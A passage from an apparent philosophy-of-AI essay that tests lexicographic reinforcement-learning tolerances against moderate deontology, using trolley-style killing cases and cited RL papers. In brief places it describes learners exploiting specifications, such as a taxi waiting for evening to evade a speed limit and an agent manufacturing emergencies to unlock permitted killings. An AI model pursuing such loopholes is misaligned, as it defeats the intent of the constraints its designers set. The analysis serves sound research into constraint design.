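For the three actions, ρ = 10 puts the cut-off at −0.1 (the thesis prints 0.1, but the formula gives a negative number), so only a survives. If we add a fourth action that would cause ten infringements and do no good, the range grows from 1 to 10, the cut-off drops to −1, and the agent picks b, which is certain to cause an infringement. Adding an atrocity that the agent would never commit has made a lesser wrong acceptable. Moderates let the stakes affect what is permissible, but adding a useless atrocity to the options doesn't raise the stakes.

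Skalse and colleagues mention a tolerance proportional to the size of the best Q-value, which would suit designers who do not know the scale of the rewards. Under the −1 scoring, this tolerance is zero whenever perfect conduct is possible and grows with the number of unavoidable infringements. They also suggest storing Q-values at low precision and using the rounding error as the tolerance. This would work much like Barrington's rounding of deontic weights, which also uses a fixed grid.

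*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) combines the per-step filter with a primary objective that minimises the expected cost of the worst single event on a robot's route, instead of the sum of all the costs. For a moral agent, this would mean counting only the gravest wrong. No number of lies would then count as much as a killing, but once the agent had killed someone, further killings would not increase the primary cost.

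The standard way of calculating a state's value from the states that follow it doesn't work with this measure, so the algorithm has to include the worst cost so far in the description of the state. Zhang and colleagues also found that a robot may circle forever, because repeating steps no worse than its worst so far doesn't raise the worst cost. They prevent this with a time limit and a heavy penalty for not finishing.

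### Many small exceptions and no large one

The main weakness of a per-step tolerance is that the agent cannot save unused tolerance for a later decision. Suppose an agent faces 100 decisions, without discounting, and the designer will accept at most one extra infringement in total. The agent might use its whole allowance every time, so the per-step tolerance has to be 0.01. At the fortieth decision, an act with a 50% chance of being an infringement would save a million people. The overall rule permits the act, because 0.5 is less than 1, but the per-step rule forbids it, because 0.5 is more than 0.01.

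The million could be any number, so the good that the per-step agent forgoes has no upper limit. Its policies can therefore be "arbitrarily worse" than the true optimum, as Miura and colleagues put it, citing a 2015 paper by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein. The per-step filter removes actions that the overall tolerance would allow.

Raising η to 0.5 would permit the fortieth act, but it would also let the agent take a 50% risk of an infringement at each of the other 99 decisions. The designer must either allow many tiny exceptions and no large one, or allow large ones at every decision. Neither option suits a moderate deontologist, who wants large exceptions to be rare and does not want small ones to be routine.

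### The agent that never arrives

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* gives a three-by-three maze in which both the fixed floor and the per-step tolerance fail. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row, and its primary objective is to reach the middle of the top row. Its secondary objective is to avoid bad tiles, one of which lies directly between the start and the goal. The direct route takes two steps and crosses this tile. A detour along the right-hand side avoids it but takes four. A sensible agent with some tolerance on the primary objective would take the detour and then enter the goal.

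The paper uses symbols, but numbers are easier to follow. If the goal is worth 100 and the discount factor is 0.9, reaching the goal on the next step is worth 100, reaching it in two steps is worth 90, and reaching it in four is worth 72.9.

A floor of 100 is out of reach until the agent is next to the goal. Until then the learner considers only the primary objective and walks straight across the bad tile. With a floor of 70 it takes the detour, because the detour's value of 72.9 is high enough. But once it is beside the goal, entering is worth 100 and bumping into the wall first is worth 90. Both values are above 70 and neither action touches a bad tile, so nothing makes the agent enter. Without discounting, every action has a value of 100 because the agent can always reach the goal later, so again nothing makes it enter.

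A per-step tolerance η has to satisfy two conditions. At the start, it must allow the detour, which is worth 17.1 less than the direct route, so η must be at least 17.1. Next to the goal, it must rule out wasting a step, which reduces the value by only 10, so η must be below 10. No value of η satisfies both conditions. In general, they are η ≥ Rγ(1 − γ²) and η < R(1 − γ), where R is the value of the goal and γ is the discount factor. They are compatible only if γ is below about 0.62, but designers usually choose a value close to 1.

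The stuck agent procrastinates. The Q-value of wasting a step is calculated on the assumption that the agent will enter the goal straight afterwards, and on the next step the same assumption makes it acceptable to waste another. If the primary objective were to return a borrowed car, the agent could decide every evening that one more day would do little harm, and never return it.

A larger maze in the paper's appendix shows that a uniform setting also treats equal sacrifices differently. Four rows of bad tiles lie between the start and the goal, with the worst in the first and last rows. Avoiding any row takes two extra steps, so the natural policy is to go around the first and last rows and walk through the two milder ones. With discounting, though, a two-step delay near the goal reduces primary value more than the same delay earlier. A per-step tolerance large enough to permit the detour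 around the last row also permits the detours around all the earlier ones. A fixed floor that permits the first detour also permits all the later ones.

An overall tolerance solves the small maze. The best attainable V1 is 90, so δ = 18 puts the cut-off at 72. The detour is worth 72.9, so it is allowed. Wasting one step on the way would lower that to 65.6, below the cut-off, and a policy of always wasting one more step never reaches the goal, so it is worth 0. The overall rule works because it counts the delays together. But this causes a problem for Q-learning, which relies on the best action depending only on the current state. Here it also depends on how much of the tolerance the agent has already used. One remedy would be to include that amount in the state, much as Zhang and colleagues include the worst cost so far. The paper suggests expanding the state in something like this way as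 a direction for research.

### One tolerance for the whole policy

Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein showed how to apply an overall tolerance exactly, by solving a series of constrained problems. For two objectives, the procedure as Miura and colleagues describe it has three steps:

1. Find the policy with the highest V1, ignoring the secondary objective, and record its value as V1*.
2. Set the cut-off at V1* − δ.
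3. Find the policy with the highest V2 among those whose V1 reaches the cut-off.

The last step is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem for which fast and exact methods exist. Its unknowns are the numbers x(s, a), which give how many times the agent can expect to take action a in state s. If R1 and R2 are the two rewards for taking an action in a state, the program is

maximise Σ x(s, a) R2(s, a) subject to Σ x(s, a) R1(s, a) ≥ V1* − δ,

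where the sums run over all states and actions. Further equations make the numbers consistent, so that the agent leaves each state as often as it enters it, apart from the start and the goal. The policy follows from the solution: the probability of action a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the total for all actions in s.

The whole tolerance appears in a single inequality, so the program can use it wherever it raises V2 the most. In the example with 100 decisions, it would use half the tolerance on the fortieth decision. The resulting policy is optimal under the tolerance rule, but it may have to choose some actions at random. Finding the best policy that never chooses at random is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

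The designer needs a complete model of the world, and the basic linear program covers every state in it, including those no sensible agent would visit. Miura and colleagues consider fewer states by searching from the initial state and expanding only the states that promising policies reach. They solve the primary problem first, then use the rough estimates of secondary cost from that search to guide the second search. The solution is still optimal if the estimates are never higher than the true costs.

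They also prove that an optimal policy exists that reaches its goal with certainty, provided that at least one policy reaches the goal from every state and that every policy that might never arrive has an infinite primary cost. A score that counts only infringements violates the second condition, because an agent that stands still forever infringes nothing. The designer could add a time limit or a small primary cost for every step, but a step cost would mix delay into a measure meant to count only infringements.

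An overall tolerance has a different weakness. It limits the extra infringements expected from the starting point, so unlikely situations hardly count. Suppose δ = 0.3 and a certain emergency has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising. The agent may then plan to commit up to 300 extra infringements in that emergency, because 300 × 0.001 = 0.3. These infringements need not serve any very great good, as long as no other use of the tolerance would do more. A per-step tolerance would limit each of those choices separately. A moderate deontologist judges an act by what is at stake when the agent acts, so she would not excuse 300 wrongs just because the emergency had been unlikely.

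### Versions for neural networks

Linear programs and tables of Q-values are impractical for an agent that takes camera images as input or steers by continuous amounts. The policy of such an agent is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, θ. The gradient of V1 is the direction in which a small change to θ raises V1 fastest, and likewise for V2. When the two gradients conflict, the algorithm needs a rule for how far to follow the secondary one.

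Skalse and colleagues use a Lagrangian, a standard device for turning a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. If k1 is the V1 that training has reached, the learner looks for parameters that maximise

V2(θ) + μ (V1(θ) − k1 + δ),

where μ ≥ 0 is a weight that the algorithm adjusts as it goes along. Whenever V1 falls below k1 − δ, μ rises and pulls the policy back towards the constraint. Whenever V1 is above that level, μ shrinks. The algorithm trains both objectives at once but uses faster learning rates for the primary one, so that in the limit it behaves as if it had finished with V1 before turning to V2.

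They prove that this method inherits the guarantees of the ordinary algorithm it is built on. If that algorithm finds a local optimum for one objective, meaning a policy that no small change would improve, the lexicographic version finds a local lexicographic optimum. The same holds for global optima. The proofs concern a tolerance that shrinks to zero during training, so a designer who keeps it at a morally chosen level cannot rely on them directly.

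The Lagrangian method measures its tolerance from k1, the value of the best conduct the agent has learned, which may be well below V1*, the value of the best conduct it could have learned. An agent that is bad at avoiding infringements is therefore held to a low standard. Skalse and colleagues report a driving task in which none of their algorithms learned to collide less often than a random driver, but the lexicographic ones still improved their secondary reward. They call this failing gracefully, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but a moral agent that cannot learn to respect the constraint should probably not go on to pursue the good.

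*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* proposes another approach, which keeps the fixed floor but avoids Q-values. While V1 is below the floor, the algorithm follows the gradient of V1. Once V1 reaches the floor, the algorithm follows the gradient of V2, corrected so that V1 does not fall. The corrected direction must lean towards the V1 gradient by at least an angle Δ, which the designer chooses. If no direction satisfies this requirement, the algorithm stops. The angle is needed because training takes steps of finite size. Removing only the part of the V2 gradient that points against V1 would leave a direction along which V1 is momentarily level, and on a curved surface a finite step in that direction can still lower V1.

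The paper proves that if the objectives are smooth and concave (dome-shaped, with no separate peaks) and the steps are small enough, each step improves the current objective without reducing the higher-ranked one, until no sufficiently cautious improvement is left. Neural networks rarely meet these conditions.

In this basic form, the agent never gives up V1 it has gained, even when V1 is well above the floor. An optional setting drops the correction while V1 is above the floor, so the agent can sacrifice the surplus to increase V2. For most purposes this is a minor improvement to training, but in a model of moderate deontology it determines whether the agent ever uses its permission to make that sacrifice.

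Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, object that both of these methods need thresholds matched to the scale of the rewards, and so need prior knowledge and repeated tuning. (The name stands for lexicographically projected policy gradient reinforcement learning.) Their algorithm places a condition on each update instead. If g1 and g2 are the gradients of V1 and V2, it looks for the direction d closest to g2 that satisfies

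g1 · d ≥ −ε.

The product g1 · d gives the rate at which V1 changes along d, so ε limits how fast an update may reduce V1. The default is ε = 0. If the gradients do not conflict, the algorithm then follows g2 unchanged. If they do, it uses

d = g2 − (g1 · g2 / ‖g1‖²) g1,

which removes the conflicting part. With more than two objectives it corrects for each higher-ranked one in turn and repeats the cycle until the direction settles, a method known as Dykstra's projection. To stop training from stalling, it also draws a random number N at each update and works only on the N highest-ranked objectives, so that V1 regularly has an update to itself.

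Qiu and colleagues prove convergence to a local or global lexicographic optimum for smooth objectives and sufficiently small steps. As stated, however, the theorem limits the step size to a multiple of g1 · d, which is zero whenever ε = 0 and the two gradients conflict. The step size must then be zero too, so the theorem guarantees little in the cases where the priority of V1 matters most.

With ε = 0, the algorithm optimizes for the strict order, so it trains an absolutist. A positive ε would not make the agent a moderate, because it applies separately to each update. With a learning rate of 0.001 and ε = 0.1, one update can lower V1 by about 0.0001, but 10,000 updates can lower it by a whole infringement. The final shortfall would depend on how long training lasted, which has no moral significance.

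A designer who wants a neural network with a genuine overall tolerance could borrow the three steps of the exact method: train a network on V1 alone to estimate V1*, set a fixed floor at V1* − δ, and train again with the optional setting that lets the agent use up any surplus. None of these papers tests this combination, and it would be only as good as the estimate of V1*.

The forms differ in what the designer has to know, what the proofs cover and what sort of moral agent they suggest:

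| Form | Needed in advance | Guarantee | Moral reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor on Q-values | A level of V1 that is attainable | None in general; fails in the maze | A set standard of conduct is good enough, and doing better earns nothing |
| Per-step tolerance | The largest shortfall acceptable in one choice | V1 within η/(1 − γ) of the best; no limit on the good forgone | Small lapses are excusable every time, large ones never |
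| Overall tolerance, solved exactly | δ and a full model of the world | V1 within δ of the best, and the highest V2 compatible with that | The agent has one allowance for wrongdoing, to spend where it does most good |
| Lagrangian method of Skalse and colleagues | A tolerance in units of V1 | As good as the underlying algorithm, for a tolerance that shrinks to zero | The same allowance, counted from the best conduct the agent has learned |
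| Projection with a fixed floor | An attainable level of V1 and the angle Δ | V1 does not fall while V2 improves, for concave objectives and small steps | Reach a decent standard, then do good without slipping back |
| Projection at each update, with ε = 0 | The ranking of the objectives | Convergence to a strict optimum, if the steps are small enough | Absolutism |

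## Comparing its verdicts with those of a moderate deontologist

Every form of the tolerance limits how much the agent may infringe, regardless of how much good the infringement does. A stakes threshold instead sets the minimum good an infringement must do to be permitted. Applying both rules to the same cases shows how much their verdicts differ.

### The same wrong at different stakes

*How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (Johnson 2019) begins with two cases. Janik discovers that a series of nuclear devices is about to kill everyone from Washington to Boston. He can stop them only with a detonator that someone has placed inside an innocent bystander, who will die if Janik removes it. Leona is a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient to save five, as in Transplant. A moderate holds that Janik may kill the bystander but Leona may not kill the patient.

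Killing scores −1 on the primary objective in both cases, but on the secondary objective it scores 5 for Leona and several million for Janik. Refraining scores 0 on both objectives in either case. If the agent has to settle on a single action, a tolerance below 1 rules out both killings, because they have the same V1. A tolerance of 1 or more admits both, and the agent commits both, because killing has the higher V2. So no value of δ forbids killing in Leona's case and permits it in Janik's.

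Alcaraz's three actions show the same thing with smaller numbers. With δ = 0.3, the agent chose c (−0.2 and 15) over a (0 and 10) and b (−1 and 20). It would still choose c if c's reward fell to 10.01, accepting a one-in-five chance of a violation to gain 0.01 in reward over a. The agent would also still reject b even if b's reward rose to a million.

Let w be the amount by which an act falls short of the best V1, and let G be how much more good it does than the best act that avoids the infringement. Under the tolerance rule, the agent should infringe when w ≤ δ and G > 0. The moderate deontologist's condition for infringing is still G ≥ T or, on a sliding scale, G ≥ T(w).

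| | Small benefit | Vast benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Small or improbable infringement | Disagreement: the learner infringes, a fixed threshold forbids it, and a sliding threshold forbids it if the benefit is below T(w) | Agreement: infringe |
| Grave and certain infringement | Agreement: refrain | Disagreement: the learner refrains, the moderate may infringe |

The bottom right cell is the more serious failure, because moderates introduced the threshold to deal with exactly this kind of case.

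The learner and the threshold deontologist both combine absolutism with consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes threshold deontologists as switching to consequentialism once the stakes are high enough. The learner's switch depends instead on the size of the wrong. It behaves like a consequentialist about infringements within δ and like an absolutist about larger ones.

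Johnson's argument for thresholds explains why this matters. She argues that respect for persons requires an agent to consider everyone affected by a choice, and that the agent does not sincerely consider people if no number of them could change the decision. She raises this objection against absolutists, but it applies equally to a learner with δ = 0.3 whenever the only way to save people is an act that is certain to kill someone. For infringements within the tolerance, the learner has the opposite fault, because the constraint that protects the victim has no effect on its choice.

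The learner also cannot treat an infringement as merely permissible, because it always takes the admissible action with the highest V2. This matches Johnson's view that Janik has a duty to kill, but not the view of moderates who think he may either kill or refrain.

### What the tolerance gets right

The best defence of the tolerance is that it models how moderates treat small risks and trivial wrongs, rather than the threshold at which they permit killing. A fixed threshold of a thousand lives would forbid even driving to the supermarket if it applied to risks of killing as well as to killings that are certain. Moderates therefore need a separate account of minor cases, and a small tolerance provides one.

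A tolerance also handles some dilemmas well. Barrington imagines a choice between two acts that both carry a high risk of killing. One has a very slightly higher risk but would cure billions of headaches. Under a theory that ignores only small probabilities, the agent must take the lower risk, however much good the other act would do. Barrington's rounding method usually treats the two acts as equal, as does a tolerance, and the agent then chooses the act that cures the headaches.

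Barrington adds that a killing should usually count as a bad outcome as well as a breach of duty. If V2 includes the harm to the victim, the learner prefers the safer of two otherwise equal drives and accepts a risk only when the gain exceeds the expected harm. This makes its conduct within the tolerance more reasonable, though still consequentialist.

The defence works only if δ is very small. A one-in-five chance of killing someone is far greater than the ordinary risk of a trip to the shops, so that comparison cannot justify a tolerance of 0.3.

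Even a small tolerance can give strange results when the agent is uncertain. In another of Barrington's cases, Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and no lives depend on it. Suppose a 1% risk of killing is acceptable and the number of other people is large. Then Ronnie ought to pull the trigger. But if he knew that the first chamber was loaded, he ought not to pull it, because he would certainly kill Amber, and if he knew that it was empty, he would have no reason to pull it. This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if you ought to do something whatever the facts turn out to be, you ought to do it now. Barrington thinks an absolutist can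 accept this.

If Ronnie can check the chamber first, what a learner in his position does depends on the form of the tolerance. With a per-step tolerance of 0.01, he does better not to look, because the filter then lets him fire. If he looked and found the first chamber loaded, the filter would stop him from firing and the other people would die.

With an overall tolerance of 0.01, the rule permits Ronnie to plan to look and then fire only if the first chamber is loaded, because this plan has a V1 of −0.01 from the starting point. He then looks and, one time in a hundred, knowingly kills Amber. A moderate would also want him to look, but would let him fire only if enough lives depended on it.

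Barrington mentions a related problem, in which an agent splits a killing into many acts that each carry a small share of the risk. He suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk. An overall tolerance does not need this correction, because it applies to the sum of the risks.

### Wrongdoing by lot

The comparison so far has covered only agents that settle on one action. An agent with an overall tolerance can often do better by choosing at random, as Miura and colleagues show with a simple example. An agent with a tolerance of 0.3 can reach its goal by either of two paths. The upper path carries a penalty of 0 on the primary objective and 1 on the secondary one, while the lower path carries a penalty of 1 on the primary objective and 0 on the secondary one.

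If the agent takes the lower path with probability p, its expected primary cost is p and its expected secondary cost is 1 − p. The lowest possible primary cost is 0, so the tolerance requires p ≤ 0.3. The secondary cost falls as p rises, so the best policy sets p = 0.3 and has a secondary cost of 0.7. An agent that cannot randomise must take the upper path every time, at a secondary cost of 1. Miura and colleagues conclude that methods that search only for deterministic policies may miss the optimum, although such policies can still be useful when people need to interpret them.

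Suppose that the primary cost is a killing. With δ = 0.3, Leona kills her healthy patient and Janik kills the bystander, each with probability 0.3. The size of the benefit doesn't affect these odds. In a thousand cases like Leona's, about 300 surgeons would kill one patient to save five, and in a thousand like Janik's, about 700 agents would let millions die.

Randomising also changes the result for Alcaraz's three actions. With the original rewards, the best policy takes c with probability 0.875 and b with probability 0.125. Its expected number of violations is 0.875 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.3, and its expected reward is 15.625, compared with 15 for c alone. If b's reward rises to a million, the best policy takes b with probability 0.3 and a with probability 0.7. The learner therefore refuses b however large its reward only if it has to choose a single action.

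According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some deontologists would have an agent who can save either a few people or many decide by flipping a fair or weighted coin. That coin decides between people who each have a claim to rescue, and on these views the agent may carry out either rescue. Leona's lot decides whether she does something forbidden. If it is wrong to kill one patient to save five, drawing the right number does not make it permissible, and if Janik may kill to save millions, he has no reason to let a draw stop him. A coin weighted by the number of people on each side would also have different odds in the two cases, whereas the learner uses 0.3 for both.

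Drawing lots differs from the everyday risks of killing that people accept. A careful driver does not usually reach a moment when she knows she is about to kill someone and can still stop, but Leona reaches that moment as soon as she has drawn the number. She could avoid it by building a machine that draws the number and operates without her. A moderate would then ask whether a 30% risk of killing is acceptable for the sake of five lives, and the answer would again depend on the benefit.

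Designers could try to exclude lots by changing the constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls limits on expected cost soft constraints, because they permit very costly acts if those acts are improbable enough. The alternative is to limit the cost of every trajectory, meaning every possible sequence of states and actions. If each infringement costs 1 and the limit is 0.3, no trajectory may contain an infringement. That rules out the lot, but also action c and the trip to the supermarket.

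Banning randomised policies is less drastic, but an agent with an overall tolerance can use a feature of its surroundings as a lottery. For example, it could kill only those patients whose record number ends in 0, 1 or 2. The state would then fully determine each choice, but the expected number of killings per patient would still be 0.3. A per-step tolerance below 1 prevents this because it rules out any action that is certain to kill, but it would also rule out Janik's killing.

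### A tolerance that depends on the benefit

The most direct repair is to keep the tolerance close to zero until the benefit reaches T. The supplement to the paper by Skalse and colleagues allows this, because its general version of their algorithm replaces the fixed tolerance with a function of the state, the objective's rank, the time step and all the current Q-values. The function must always be positive and must converge over time. Skalse and colleagues had more modest uses in mind, but the inputs include the Q-values for the secondary objective, so a designer can also use the function to build a threshold.

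Let η₀ be a very small tolerance and η₁ a large one. In each state, the agent does the following:

1. Among the actions with the highest Q1, it finds the highest Q2 and calls this B. This is the most good it can do while respecting the constraint as well as possible.
2. Among the actions whose Q1 is within η₁ of the highest, it finds the highest Q2 and calls this C.
3. If C − B is at least T, it sets the tolerance to η₁. Otherwise it sets the tolerance to η₀.
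4. It filters the actions with that tolerance and picks the one with the highest Q2.

Suppose T is 1,000 lives, η₁ is 1 and η₀ is one in a million. Leona could save five people by killing, so her tolerance stays at η₀ and she refrains. Janik could save millions, so his tolerance rises to 1 and he kills the bystander. The one-in-a-billion risk of driving to the supermarket is below η₀, so the agent can go shopping. If we treat the points in Alcaraz's example as lives, the agent picks a with the original rewards and b once b is worth a million. A moderate would want these verdicts, and η₀ still allows negligible risks, as the original tolerance rightly did.

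Without the restriction in step 2, C would cover every action. Suppose one of them would save a million people by killing ten. That action would raise the tolerance to 1 and then fail the filter, because its V1 is −10. The agent could then commit a single killing for a trivial gain. Alcaraz's percentage tolerance had a similar fault.

The repaired learner still gets some cases wrong. For example, it refuses to take a 20% risk of killing someone to save 300 people, because 300 is less than 1,000. On a sliding scale that required a fifth as much good to justify a fifth of the risk, 300 would be enough. The designer could add more steps between η₀ and η₁. With enough steps the rule approaches the sliding scale T(w), which may amount to a fixed exchange rate between lives and infringements.

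*Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* takes this approach explicitly in a different field. The 2024 paper describes a "resilient" method, which it credits to Hounie and colleagues, for constraining a forecasting model's errors. The method loosens a constraint until the marginal gain in average performance equals the marginal penalty for loosening it further. Suppose a designer applied it to the surgeon and set the penalty at 1,000 lives per expected killing. Leona's tolerance would stay at zero, because loosening the constraint would save only five lives per killing. Janik's tolerance would rise to its maximum. Both verdicts match the moderate's, but the method reaches them by trading infringements against lives.

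Above the threshold, the repaired learner maximises the good within the limit η₁. If η₁ is 10 and it can either kill one person to save 1,000,000 or kill ten to save 1,000,001, it kills ten. Counting the victims in the secondary objective helps a little, because the nine extra killings must then save at least ten more people. But few moderates would be happy with nine extra killings for a net gain of one life.

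The repaired learner may also create emergencies, a known difficulty for moderate deontology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Larry Alexander's objection that, if the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it may seem permissible to pull one more person into danger and then save everyone by killing an innocent person. Suppose 999 people are in danger and T is 1,000. The learner calculates the Q1 of pulling someone in as if it will behave perfectly afterwards, so this step appears to involve no infringement. The Q2 of the same step includes the 1,000 people it will then be able to save. It therefore pulls the extra person in, which reaches the threshold, and then kills the innocent person. The designer could score endangering people as an infringement too, but would have to anticipate every other way of raising the stakes. Alcaraz's taxi, which waited for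 evening so that the speed limit would no longer apply, shows that learners do find such routes.

A more practical danger is that, with the repaired tolerance, an estimate of V2 that is far too high can lead the agent to kill. The ordinary tolerance ignores the size of the benefit, so a mistaken estimate can only change the choice among actions that already pass the filter. Barrington's main argument for absolute constraints concerns this risk. He argues that if an AI system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to have found a case in which we would want it to. The same reasoning applies, with less force, to an agent that concludes that a thousand lives depend on one killing.

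It also weakens the mathematical guarantees. The full convergence proof of Skalse and colleagues does not cover a tolerance large enough to admit a killing in place of a harmless act. Their weaker bound still holds, but it depends on the largest tolerance the function can return. With η₁ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, V1 can fall up to 100 infringements short of the best. The bound is the same for a learner whose tolerance is always 1, however rare emergencies are.

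The repair also makes it easier to see how a policy could keep oscillating, a possibility Skalse and colleagues left open. If the estimate of C − B keeps crossing T, the tolerance switches between η₀ and η₁, and the agent alternates between refusing to kill and killing.

The repaired rule still filters actions by the primary objective and then maximises the secondary one, but it is lexicographic only in form. With a fixed tolerance, V1 alone determines which actions are admissible, whereas under the repaired rule, whether two actions tie on the primary objective also depends on how much good they do. The repaired rule can also produce cycles. Suppose T is 1,000, η₁ is 2, and three options have (V1, V2) values of (0, 0), (−1, 600) and (−2, 1,200). Offered these two at a time, the agent chooses the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, so no ranking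 of the three is consistent with its choices. A fixed tolerance can produce similar cycles with smaller infringements.

### An order that reverses in emergencies

The other repair keeps the tolerance unchanged and uses the state-dependent order of Wray and colleagues. The constraint normally comes first. In emergency states, where at least T is at stake, it only breaks ties. Leona is in an ordinary state and refrains, while Janik is in an emergency and kills. If the method never randomises, neither of them decides by lot. The rule also closely follows the encyclopedia's description, because consequentialism takes over at the threshold.

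The stakes were much lower when Wray and colleagues tested their driving example on road maps of ten American cities, with a 10% chance that an attentive driver would become tired. In the Boston case they show, the car took direct routes while the driver was attentive. Once the driver was tired, it chose longer routes on roads where it could drive itself.

A moral version needs a careful definition of an emergency. Suppose a million people will die unless a surgeon gives a harmless injection, and she could also kill a healthy patient to save five others. If any state with a million lives at stake counts as an emergency, she gives the injection and kills the patient too, because the emergency suspends the constraint for every act, including those that do nothing to avert it.

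Johnson rejects this way of understanding thresholds. She holds that a constraint still applies when an agent permissibly infringes it, since otherwise the people whose deaths would be useful become expendable. The designer can avoid this problem by counting a state as an emergency only if at least T depends on the infringement itself. But this definition requires the same comparison of B and C as the first repair, so it again relies on estimates of V2.

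Johnson uses another pair of cases to show what remains of the constraint. Claudia, a wealthy entrepreneur, saves 10,000 lives by giving a million dollars to charity. Janik, in a variant of his case, kills one person to save 10,001. Each saves 10,000 lives on balance, and Johnson supposes that each is morally required to act. She thinks Claudia may feel simply proud, while Janik should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls "tragic-remorse", and that reparations are often appropriate after such an act. A learner with two objectives at least records the difference, since V1 is 0 for Claudia and −1 for Janik even if the order has reversed. The designer could make that record affect later conduct by adding a duty to make amends after any infringement, of the same kind as the duties that arise after a violation.

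In an emergency, the reversed order also makes the agent kill ten people instead of one to save a single extra life. A tolerance of 100 lives on the good could help, because the agent could then choose the plan with the fewest killings among those that fall no more than 100 lives short of the best outcome. But it may then let 100 people die to avoid one killing. Moderates who still give the agent's own wrongs extra weight past the threshold might accept that.

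A stranger problem arises when an ordinary decision can lead to an emergency. Suppose a surgeon is offered a job at a hospital where she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of facing an emergency like Janik's. This is an ordinary decision, so the constraint comes first. She knows that she would kill in the emergency, so taking the job has a V1 of −0.001 and declining it has a V1 of 0. She therefore declines, however many patients she would have treated and even if nobody else could have handled the emergency. A small tolerance would let her accept, but she would decline again if an emergency were sufficiently likely. The first repair makes the opposite mistake, because it calculates Q1 as if the agent will never infringe the constraint later.

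A result from Wray and colleagues helps to explain this. They treat each group of states as a player in a game, choosing the actions for its own states according to its own priorities. They prove that the final policy is a Nash equilibrium, so no player can do better by changing only its own actions. The best strategy for the group of ordinary states may be to keep the agent out of the emergency states.

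*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) uses a different algorithm, which first finds a policy for each context as if that context covered the whole world. It then combines these policies so that in each state the agent follows the policy for that state's context. The designer also ranks the contexts, and if a state belongs to two of them, the agent follows the policy for the higher-ranked one. This algorithm would let the surgeon take the job, because the policy for ordinary contexts is computed on the assumption that she would refrain from killing in any emergency.

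Policies that the algorithm computes separately can send an agent in circles, with one directing it into an area and another directing it out. Rustagi and colleagues call a policy conflicted if there is any state from which the agent can never reach its goal. They tested their method on simulated underwater sampling, warehouse deliveries and taxi rides. Simply combining the policies gave conflict rates of 6.7% for the taxi, 19.8% for the underwater robot and 34.2% for the warehouse robot. In a test with a physical robot, the combined policy failed to reach the goal.

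Their solution keeps the actions for higher-ranked contexts fixed and recalculates the policies for lower-ranked ones until every state has a route to the goal. In the simulations, this removed all the conflicts, and the agents always reached their goals. For the surgeon, though, it could bring back the earlier problem. If emergencies rank highest, the algorithm keeps the killing fixed, and any recalculated policy for ordinary states must take it into account.

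This assumes that the agent can recognise an emergency. Rustagi and colleagues also tested a version that had to infer the contexts from ten expert demonstrations. It still reached the goal in over 96% of the underwater and warehouse trials, but the taxi's success rate fell from 100% to about 63% and varied widely between trials. Moral emergencies are rare, so demonstrations of them would be scarce, and a surgeon who mistakes an ordinary day for an emergency may kill one patient to save five. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a context, and which priorities go with it, is partly an ethical question.

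Reversing the order removes the limit on infringements in emergency states, where the usual primary objective becomes secondary. The total number of infringements then depends on how often emergencies occur and how many killings the greatest good requires. Wray and colleagues' proof of convergence also needs their extra assumption about the order in which groups of states settle. Rustagi and colleagues guarantee a policy that can reach the goal from every state, if such a policy exists, but this does not limit infringements.

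The reversed order can more plausibly be called lexicographic than the first repair, because one objective strictly comes first in each state, apart from any tolerance the designer adds. Wray and colleagues also give an example in which no fixed weights on the objectives reproduce the resulting policy. But no single objective has priority in every state, and when the agent may kill depends on which states are classed as emergencies. In both repairs the designer has to supply T as a separate number, because no value of δ can replace it.

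## Testing whether the tolerance is a trade-off in disguise

A designer might choose a lexicographic learner to avoid setting a rate at which benefits outweigh wrongdoing. She has to specify only how far V1 may fall below its best value, not how many lives justify a killing. But Wray and colleagues introduced their tolerance because a strict order allows no trade-offs. If the tolerance is just such a rate in disguise, the designer would do better to set the rate explicitly.

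An agent that makes the trade-off explicit maximises the weighted sum V2 + λV1, where λ is a fixed weight. With λ = 1,000 and V2 counted in lives, one expected killing cancels out 1,000 lives saved. A tolerance is a trade-off in disguise to the extent that it leads to the same choices as a weighted sum.

### The price of one more unit of tolerance

The Lagrangian that Skalse and colleagues use in training also reveals the price. For the tolerance rule it is

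V2(π) + λ (V1(π) − V1* + δ), with λ ≥ 0.

The bracketed term is the unused part of the tolerance. It is zero when the policy uses the whole tolerance and negative when the policy exceeds it. V1* and δ are the same for every policy, so a policy that maximises this expression for a given λ also maximises V2 + λV1.

Let v(δ) be the highest V2 the agent can reach with a tolerance of δ. Then λ is the slope of v, or the amount of V2 gained per unit of extra tolerance. We can estimate λ for a trained agent by solving the problem again with a slightly larger tolerance and dividing the gain in V2 by the increase in δ.

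Alcaraz's three actions have V1 and V2 values of 0 and 10 for a, −0.2 and 15 for c, and −1 and 20 for b. If the agent may randomise, raising δ from 0 to 0.2 shifts it from a to c and gains 5 points for 0.2 of a violation, so λ is 25. Raising δ from 0.2 to 1 shifts it from c to b and gains 5 points for 0.8 of a violation, so λ is 6.25. With δ = 0.3, the agent therefore behaves as if it weighted each violation at 6.25 points of reward. An agent that must pick one action chooses c at this tolerance, and so does a weighted sum with any λ between 6.25 and 25.

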